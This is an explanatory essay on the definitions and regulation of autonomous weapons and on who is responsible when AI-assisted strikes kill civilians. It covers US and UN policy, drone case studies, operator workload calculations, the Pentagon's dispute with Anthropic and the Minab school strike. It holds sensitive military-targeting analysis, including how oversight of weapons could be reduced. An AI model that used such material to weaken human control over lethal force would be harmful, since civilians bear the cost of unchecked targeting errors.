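The directive classifies a weapon by who chooses its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same while an operator watches and can stop it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these categories to the looser terms common in academic writing. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot attack until that person has chosen the target, which roughly describes a semi-autonomous weapon. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon attacks unless that person stops it, which is closest to the operator-supervised kind. People often say "out of the loop" when nobody can step in after launch. Patriot's crew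 is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, so switching modes can change the weapon's category.

Whether a weapon steers itself does not affect whether it counts as autonomous. The Lupynis drone flies its last 500 metres alone, but it is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target vehicle. A weapon also does not need modern AI to be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the US definition.

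The rules for using a weapon can matter as much to human control as its design. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and the company has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator decides whether to attack each target a drone finds. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly uses the Altius, a potentially autonomous weapon, as a semi-autonomous one.

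A UN expert group that met in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 took the opposite approach. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair said that the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose or main function. An Altius could therefore count as semi-autonomous under US policy but autonomous under the group's description. The UN approach is harder to evade, since a unit under pressure can change a weapon's setting in seconds. It also covers weapons that fire only with a person's approval, merely because they could fire without it.

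### Judgment or control

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The directive does not require a person in the loop. The department has never defined "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the UN explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Just Security lists the main factors as the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

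Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition either. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control. It considers users' practical understanding of how the system works a key component of that control. In another statement to the UN group, the coalition adds that users must understand a weapon's effects where they use it, which depends on the weapon being predictable and reliable.

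The two standards differ most over what happens after launch. A commander can think carefully about an attack and then release a weapon whose choice of target nobody can foresee. That could satisfy a generous reading of "appropriate judgment", but it would fail a test of control, because the commander's decision does not determine what the weapon hits. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes the same problem for the operator, who may not know precisely which target an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where.

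Governments that want room for autonomy object that "control" could imply constant manual operation. Türkiye stated in September 2026 that the UN group's references to control should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots is asking for less than that. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the others.

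The UN group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, supports a more concrete test in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It backs a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Engineers could at least partly check whether a weapon meets this test, for instance by releasing it on a test range a hundred times and counting how often it attacks something its operators did not expect.

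### Five hard cases

Russia's V2U attack drone best fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Captured V2Us had no components for a link to an operator, so nobody could stop one after launch, and Just Security reports that the drone can apparently find, select and attack targets by itself. A drone without such a link would still be semi-autonomous if its crew had programmed it to strike only one particular fuel depot. The V2U is probably autonomous, given its recognition software and behaviour in flight, but outsiders cannot see what instructions a crew gave it on a particular day.

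In Ukraine's Spiderweb raid of June 2025, small quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. They used a good deal of software but were not autonomous in the US sense. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then correct their course if they lost the signal, choose among the targets with onboard recognition software and detonate on impact. The software may therefore have decided which aircraft to hit, but only within a group that people had chosen. This is also an easy case because aircraft parked on a military airfield were unlikely to move or mix with civilian traffic before the drones arrived.

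The evidence about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is much weaker. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use by government forces in Libya to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the whole of a precision strike. From the ground, an autonomous drone that picks a truck itself would look the same as a semi-autonomous one that loses its connection after an operator has marked the truck. STM's statement about intended use does not show how anyone used the drone in Libya, so the case remains unproven.

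Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target in a 2026 test, but relied on a map drawn by a person. If the map only marked where the drone could attack, the drone was autonomous under the US definition, because an area is not a target group. The person still had a real form of control. Limiting a drone to an empty training range rules out most of the ways it could hurt a civilian, although limiting it to a village rules out very few.

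Just Security also describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade spots a formation of enemy tanks and launches a drone swarm against it. This is a semi-autonomous attack, because the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered for cover. The US definitions do not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

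After 20 minutes, a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the brigade saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 5 minutes, the area is about 20 square kilometres. A larger area makes the swarm more likely to find a different tank, perhaps a friendly one or one whose crew is surrendering.

The UN chair said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they identified. If the system chooses within a category or class of targets, it counts as autonomous. A swarm that attacks "any tank within 10 kilometres" is therefore autonomous, even though the same people launched it for the same purpose. According to another UN transcript, some delegations wanted the tighter wording "group of specific targets", which would probably require people to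 identify each tank and not just the formation. An army could also let the original order expire after a set time or once the formation breaks up, so that the swarm needs new approval, but jamming may block the request.

### Six seconds per target

Suppose one person supervises 20 drones and all of them find a target within the same two minutes. The person then has 120/20 = 6 seconds for each approval. More generally, if $m$ people share $n$ targets that appear within a time $T$, each decision gets

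$$t = \frac{mT}{n}$$

Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment needed an average of 82 seconds per problem. Some problems involved replanning a route, so this average is only a rough guide to how long it takes to check a target. The table shows what it would take to give each of the 20 targets more time.

| Time for each decision | People needed if all 20 targets appear within two minutes | Time one person needs for all 20 |
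|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 82 seconds | 14 | 27 minutes |

Using 14 people to approve targets for 20 drones removes most of the saving in pilots. But one person could give every target 82 seconds if the drones found them over 27 minutes, so the ratio of people to weapons matters less than how many decisions are needed at once. Spacing out the drones, as a bomber unit can do with take-offs, helps with fixed targets but much less with targets that move or shoot back.

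Overload also has opposite effects in the loop and on the loop. Suppose the operator needs 30 seconds to check a target and so manages four in two minutes. If the operator is in the loop and must approve every attack, the other 16 drones do not attack. If the operator is on the loop and the drones attack unless stopped, 16 attacks go ahead unchecked. An operator in the loop can let more drones attack by approving without checking, and automation bias makes this more likely. Requiring approval therefore stays safer only if commanders accept that some targets will escape.

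An operator can formally avoid this problem by approving a whole group of targets at once. If the 20 targets are one formation, the operator can spend the full two minutes on a single decision that covers them all. The US definition allows this, because an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of each target. One person can therefore direct a large swarm and stay within the semi-autonomous category, provided the target group is specific. The directive's examples of flights, formations and flotillas suggest that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, but Just Security notes that the department has not said how tightly bounded a group must be.

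### What a person must know for approval to count

The law of armed conflict is a starting point. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. To apply those rules, someone approving a strike needs to know what the target is, how good the evidence is, who else is nearby and whether the information is still current. The information can be out of date even when people make every decision. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

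The approver must also know what the weapon will do next, including if the link fails. If they have any doubt, they must be able to ask for a second look, refuse, or, where the weapon allows it, call off an attack already under way. An operator who can only press "approve" before a timer runs out has almost none of these options.

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 formally made the decision to fire, but they knew little beyond a misleading symbol on their screen. They exercised judgment only in the limited sense that they could have declined to fire.

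Six seconds may be enough in other cases. A Shahed crossing open sky at night carries nobody, looks like little else and is heading for a city. An operator confirming that an interceptor has locked onto one has few doubts to resolve compared with an operator targeting a van on a village road. This supports the American view that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, but it does not justify leaving the level undefined for a given weapon and job.

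An army could measure it in advance. Suppose recognition software is right about 95% of targets and its errors are independent. A group of 20 then contains one wrong target on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Testers could insert wrong targets at about that rate, give operators the time they would have in combat, and count how many of these the operators reject. If operators approve nearly all the wrong targets, their approval adds little to the software's decision.

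People can also make the decision easier before launch. In 2023 the UN group concluded that states should train the operators of these weapons and limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC proposes two firmer limits. Autonomous weapons should never target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which that would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. They should also attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out targets whose status can change, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike.

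The Harpy could meet both limits if it attacked only military radars. But many drone attacks in Ukraine target soldiers on foot or supply vehicles, some of which may be ordinary trucks. An army that accepted the ICRC's limits would still need a person to choose those targets, so it could not save pilots' time by automating that choice. This may be one reason military powers resist such limits.

### US rules in late 2026

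The 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Besides appropriate human judgment, it requires weapons to show adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate them to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the US military does not currently authorise the use of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No reports contradict this, but the department has not said so directly.

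The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, since it defines weapons that need no further human intervention and sets conditions for them. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive has always kept an operator in the loop, which may describe current practice.

The targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That would reduce human involvement, moving people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" but sets no ethical rules for such systems. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it.

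On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until September 3 to review and update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had asked the department what it was considering and told NOTUS he feared it would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wants Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

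The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something close to that on June 10, in its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the main provisions. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and switch to manual control if it fails. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

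These provisions are more specific about what operators can do than the directive's "appropriate levels" of judgment, a phrase the bill keeps. They don't specify how long an operator should have for each decision. The House committee's version, approved on June 5, is shorter and mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy. Neither version was law when Liang wrote in the summer. The Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

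### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute made these definitions a public issue. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and it rejected contract changes that would have removed them. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

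Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Just Security lists similar weaknesses in autonomous weapons generally: unexpected interactions with their surroundings, enemy hacking and unintended attacks. An official later told NOTUS that the Pentagon holds operators and their commanders, not the software, responsible for using AI tools lawfully. If the law and the chain of command already govern the use of force, a supplier that adds its own limits is overruling the government on lawful operations.

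Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about what "lawful" covers. US policy permits fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions, and the Pentagon can change those conditions, so a promise to stay within the law does not rule such weapons out. Anthropic's safeguard would have mattered only if the Pentagon wanted to use Claude in such a weapon. The Pentagon could reply that it cannot plan around a contract term that has no settled meaning. If Claude directed the swarm that chased the scattered tanks, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether the army had broken the contract.

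The safeguard also left much military work unaffected. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the decisions, and the attacks may not have involved any fully autonomous weapons. Limited human attention constrains these decisions just as it constrains an operator with 20 drones.

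### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

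Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker wording, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. The ICRC had called the requirements on predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. Without them, the text still requires control but gives less guidance on how a state could show that it has control.

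The treaty's members then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on November 21. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that they gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

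Decisions under the convention need consensus among its 128 members, so any one of them can block a treaty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* on WFTV. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, whereas Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September that favoured negotiating legally binding rules. The counts differ in wording and date, but the gap suggests that many governments support talks without having committed to a treaty.

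For now, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other weapon. Russia and the United States argue that those laws are enough, while other states want new rules to close gaps in accountability (bdnews24, 2026). Türkiye accepted the September report only on the understanding that it creates no new obligations.

### Limits on weapons per operator

None of these rules appears to limit how many weapons one person may control. The Pentagon's summary of its directive mentions no such limit, and neither does Liang's account of the Senate bill. The UN group's conclusions concern the kind of target and the length and scope of an operation. US civil aviation rules, by contrast, let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

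A single limit on the number of weapons per operator would be hard to justify, because the workload depends on the task. A limit of five would be too loose for an operator who has to tell soldiers from civilians on five video feeds, and needlessly strict for one who supervises a barrier of interceptors over the sea. A limit on how many targets can await one person's approval at once would fit the evidence better.

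The directive already requires testing under realistic conditions, which could include the planned number of drones per operator, jamming, and many targets at once. The Senate bill would assign this testing to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill also requires records of target selection. These would be more useful if they also showed when each target appeared and when the operator approved it, so that investigators could see whether the operator had time to look at it.

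## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Investigators may learn from records that an operator had six seconds to approve a strike that killed civilians. They still have to decide whom to hold responsible, and the answer depends on the kind of responsibility they mean.

### Moral, criminal, command and state responsibility

People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew the relevant facts. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, adds that they must have been free to choose among alternatives.

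Criminal responsibility also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. Some other courts have convicted people for recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. An honest mistake is not normally a war crime, even if it was careless.

Command responsibility concerns a superior's failure to act. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects war victims, requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

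A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break international law, even if no one acted with a guilty mind. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, although it accepts many of the Protocol's rules as binding customary law.

Criminal and command responsibility are hardest to establish for weapons that choose their own targets. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that software cannot form criminal intent, and that the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. According to the paper, the leading legal authority weighs against the argument that a commander who knew the system's documented capabilities "should have known" what would happen, because a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm. Article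 28 also concerns crimes by subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias began with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Matthias thought that machines that learn during use break this arrangement. In his example, a Mars rover learns from its own video which terrain is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover's decision rested on what it had learned on Mars. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap. He considered it unrealistic to give up these machines, so he wanted morality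 and law to adapt.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons and reached a stricter conclusion. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own.

1. Killing in war is permissible only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmer responsible for what the weapon chooses.
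3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible for it either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.

So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow wrote about future weapons whose choices reflect their own experience and goals. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. His argument therefore probably does not cover a drone that compares camera images with fixed learned patterns, even if nobody can call it back.

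**Someone must be held responsible.** Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened, and no one can be prosecuted unless the people responsible can be identified.

One objection to Sparrow is that war already causes deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as when a well-maintained bomb's guidance fails. Suppose one weapon kills ten civilians, with someone to blame for each death, and another does the same job but kills two, with nobody to blame. Sparrow's premise rules out the second weapon, but civilians living nearby would surely prefer it. He replies that accidents are regrettable exceptions, whereas he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His reply is a good reason to demand accountability, but a weaker reason to ban a weapon that kills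 fewer civilians.

Some philosophers consider the gap less serious than Sparrow does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls them deflationists because they believe existing institutions can deal with the remaining uncertainty. Courts and insurers already handle many accidents in which nobody did wrong.

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing a weapon's programmers. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on that risk. Also, the more a weapon learns for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control it.

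But programmers decide how much a weapon can learn after delivery, how thoroughly to test it, and whether to release it when nobody can predict what its software will do. Sparrow agrees that negligent designers are to blame. His defenders can fairly reply that this makes programmers responsible for releasing the weapon, not for a particular killing months later, but that still leaves them responsible for a good deal.

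The most serious objection to Sparrow's argument, which he raises himself, is that the commander should answer for a wrongful strike. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the people they kill. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon knows that it may choose the wrong target, so the same rule should apply.

Sparrow answers that the comparison ignores the fact that these weapons choose their own targets. Armies buy them because they choose well, and the officer's order influences the choice but does not determine it. He likens them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to take the blame. The adults who send them do not fully control them. Punishing the officer for the weapon's choice would therefore be unfair.

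The comparison counts at least as much against his argument as for it. Most people blame adults for sending children to fight, whatever each child then does, and recruiting children under 15 is a war crime. Likewise, an officer can be responsible for releasing a weapon with a known error rate without having chosen its victim. If nobody measured the error rate, the officer is to blame for using an untested weapon. This leaves a gap in responsibility only where a weapon behaves in a way that careful testing could not have revealed.

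Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Victims' relatives would then know who is responsible. But agreeing to take the blame does not put a person at fault, so the proposal is convincing only if the volunteer can also stop the weapon from being used.

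Sparrow later qualified his position in *Robots and respect*, conceding that the strongest form of the case against these weapons depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means its commanders use to kill, whether using it shows disrespect for the enemy depends largely on convention. He still thinks the case is strong enough to justify a ban.

**The machine.** Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but neither would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. If it did, we would owe it an apology if we punished it wrongly, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from harm.

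The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up this part of the argument. Withdrawing a faulty drone model could serve one purpose of punishment, preventing further harm, without causing any suffering. But it is closer to a product recall than to a punishment, and it leaves a bereaved family with nobody to question. For the drones now in use, Sparrow's premise about the machine is the hardest of the four to dispute.

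### When a supervisor exists but has too much to do

Sparrow expected that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem he raised about responsibility in the short to medium term. He added that a version of the problem remains when that person depends on a computer's picture of the situation, as a fighter pilot does when a display labels aircraft as friend or foe. In a similar case in 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado because of a misleading symbol.

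An overloaded supervisor can press the button, but she has neither the knowledge nor enough time to consider alternatives. Matthias says we would not blame a technician who loses a remotely steered rover in a Martian sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. It would be just as unfair to blame an operator for failing to see in six seconds what takes thirty seconds to notice.

But the number of drones an operator supervises, unlike the distance to Mars, is someone's choice. It may be impossible to predict which target the software will get wrong, but experiments have shown fairly well what happens to people who have to make too many decisions at once. Whoever set the workload had time to think and could have chosen differently. When the operator is overloaded, much of the responsibility therefore moves to that person, who was probably nowhere near the controls.

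### The same strike in four versions

In a hypothetical case, recognition software marks a white van on a village road as a military supply truck. A drone destroys the van, killing a baker and his son, who had stopped to unload bread. Anyone watching the video for 30 seconds would have realised the mistake.

| What the operator did | Who mainly answers for the deaths | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
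| Approved this one target, with two minutes to look | The operator | Whether she could have seen the mistake |
| Approved it as one of 20 targets within two minutes | Whoever planned the attack, with a share for the operator | Whether she was free to let targets go |
| Approved only an area in which the drones could attack | Whoever chose the area | What that person knew about civilians there |
| Followed a ratio of 20 drones per person set by a superior | The superior | What the superior knew, or should have found out, about that ratio |

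In all four versions the state is responsible if its forces skipped a precaution they could have taken.

In the case with one target, the operator had control, and the evidence was on her screen. If she only glanced at the van before pressing the button, she is morally responsible for her carelessness, and her army could discipline her for negligence. A war crimes conviction would be unlikely unless she had seen the bread and attacked anyway, or had knowingly taken the risk and was tried by a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for conviction. If a cloud had hidden the van for the whole two minutes, she would have to explain why she approved a target she could not see. Her commander would share the blame if he had ignored earlier careless approvals.

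With six seconds for each target, the operator could not have noticed the bread, but she knew she had not checked. If her commanders accepted that unchecked targets would escape, she could have let the van go, and she shares responsibility for approving the strike. If they expected her to approve whatever the software marked, she had little freedom to refuse in practice.

The larger share of the responsibility belongs to whoever planned for 20 drones to find their targets at the same time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the targets. Spreading the 20 decisions over ten minutes would have given the operator 30 seconds for each. If that was possible, the planner could have arranged it before launch, with far more time to think than the operator had.

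*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports how Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the developer Swarmer, assigns responsibility when drones are given an area to attack. He imagines ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area, which NATO calls a "kill box". He says whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are there, and compares this to firing a Grad, a truck that launches salvos of unguided rockets. He also says an operator can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but not with a swarm. The order to attack is therefore the last point at which a person controls the outcome.

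This is almost the same as Sparrow's artillery comparison, and it restricts swarms more than Kupriienko may intend. If the person giving the order must make sure that the area is free of civilians, a swarm can be used only where unguided rockets could be. It could not attack on a village road, however good its recognition software was.

A commander may instead rely on the software to tell trucks from vans. Suppose 40 vehicles use the road while the approval lasts, 10 of them military, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. On average it will strike 9.5 military vehicles and 1.5 civilian ones, so about 14% of the vehicles it strikes will be civilian. A commander could have calculated this from the error rate and the traffic. One who knew only the error rate would have expected far fewer mistakes, and is responsible for not asking about the traffic.

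Responsibility is harder to establish when the situation changes after the order. According to Just Security, if a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives and the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether command responsibility applies to the commander who approved the original target.

In the last version, a superior who never saw the van set the operator's workload. If trials had shown that operators with 20 drones each approve wrong targets and the superior kept that ratio anyway, he was reckless in the ordinary sense of the word. If nobody had run trials, he is responsible for not finding out, which is a lesser fault.

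The operator and the superior may both escape criminal liability. An operator who honestly believed a van was a military truck committed no war crime, and command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the superior himself acted with intent, or with recklessness if the court accepts that standard. This leaves a gap in criminal law, though it is fairly clear who was morally responsible.

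### The moral crumple zone

Investigators and the public may still blame the operator in all four versions, because she pressed the button. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

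One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" on its front page.

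Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots. Elish also blames the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover fails, the rules leave only the pilot to blame. An army could create the same problem by certifying a swarm as under human control because each attack waits for someone to press "approve".

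In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. The driver, who may have been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish objects that operators in a moral crumple zone take more than their fair share of the blame, but this case shows that they may still deserve some of it.

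Elish's cases do not prove that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Both inquiries into the Tornado shooting also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions, mainly in the United States, so her argument is better evidence about the first weeks after an accident than about what a military court would decide.

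### The school in Minab

In the most thoroughly reported recent case, which did not involve drones, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. The strike also shows how hard it can be to determine who is responsible when many people each did a small part of the work.

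Most of what is known about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites unnamed officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that walls had separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and that satellite images from the following year showed a football field. It adds that an analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

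Some staff expected Maven, the AI targeting system made by the American company Palantir, to catch such contradictions. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data. This illustrates Sparrow's point about disclosed limits, since the supplier had left the risk of bad data with the user, but some users believed the software guarded against it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for signs that a target is no longer valid, so it could evidently have built one earlier if asked.

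Decisions higher up made it less likely that a person would notice the error. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS reports that US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disbanded most such units.

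Officials described a series of preventable lapses rather than one decisive error. By their account, Minab most resembles the version with the ratio. The people who set the pace and the staffing had the most control, although what they knew about the risks is not public. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That finding is about the country and does not settle whether any individual had the knowledge a conviction would require.

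In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers would hold back the Pentagon's report on the Minab school until at least after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

### Remedies for unclear responsibility

An ordinary log shows that the operator approved the strike on the van at 14:06. If investigators had only that entry, she would become the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure she had little control over. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with drone swarms in emergencies, recommends also recording what the operator could see when approving. For an armed swarm, the log should also record how many other targets were waiting and who had set the number of drones.

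Kupriienko says that one aim of Swarmer's testing is to trace every error to its cause, and the Pentagon has begun to ask for something similar from its programmers. A rule that took effect on September 8, 2026, makes development teams fully accountable for AI-written code and requires a record of the models and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Logs are less useful for one-way drones, which destroy their records when they explode and cannot send them back first if they have no data link.

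A named officer could sign for the number of drones per operator on each kind of mission, along with the evidence behind that number. Holding the officer responsible would be fair because he would control the ratio. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a related arrangement for a ground robot. The commander sees several courses of action with their risks, chooses one, and leaves the robot to carry it out within set limits. The arrangement depends on honest risk estimates, which few armies have for operators with 20 drones.

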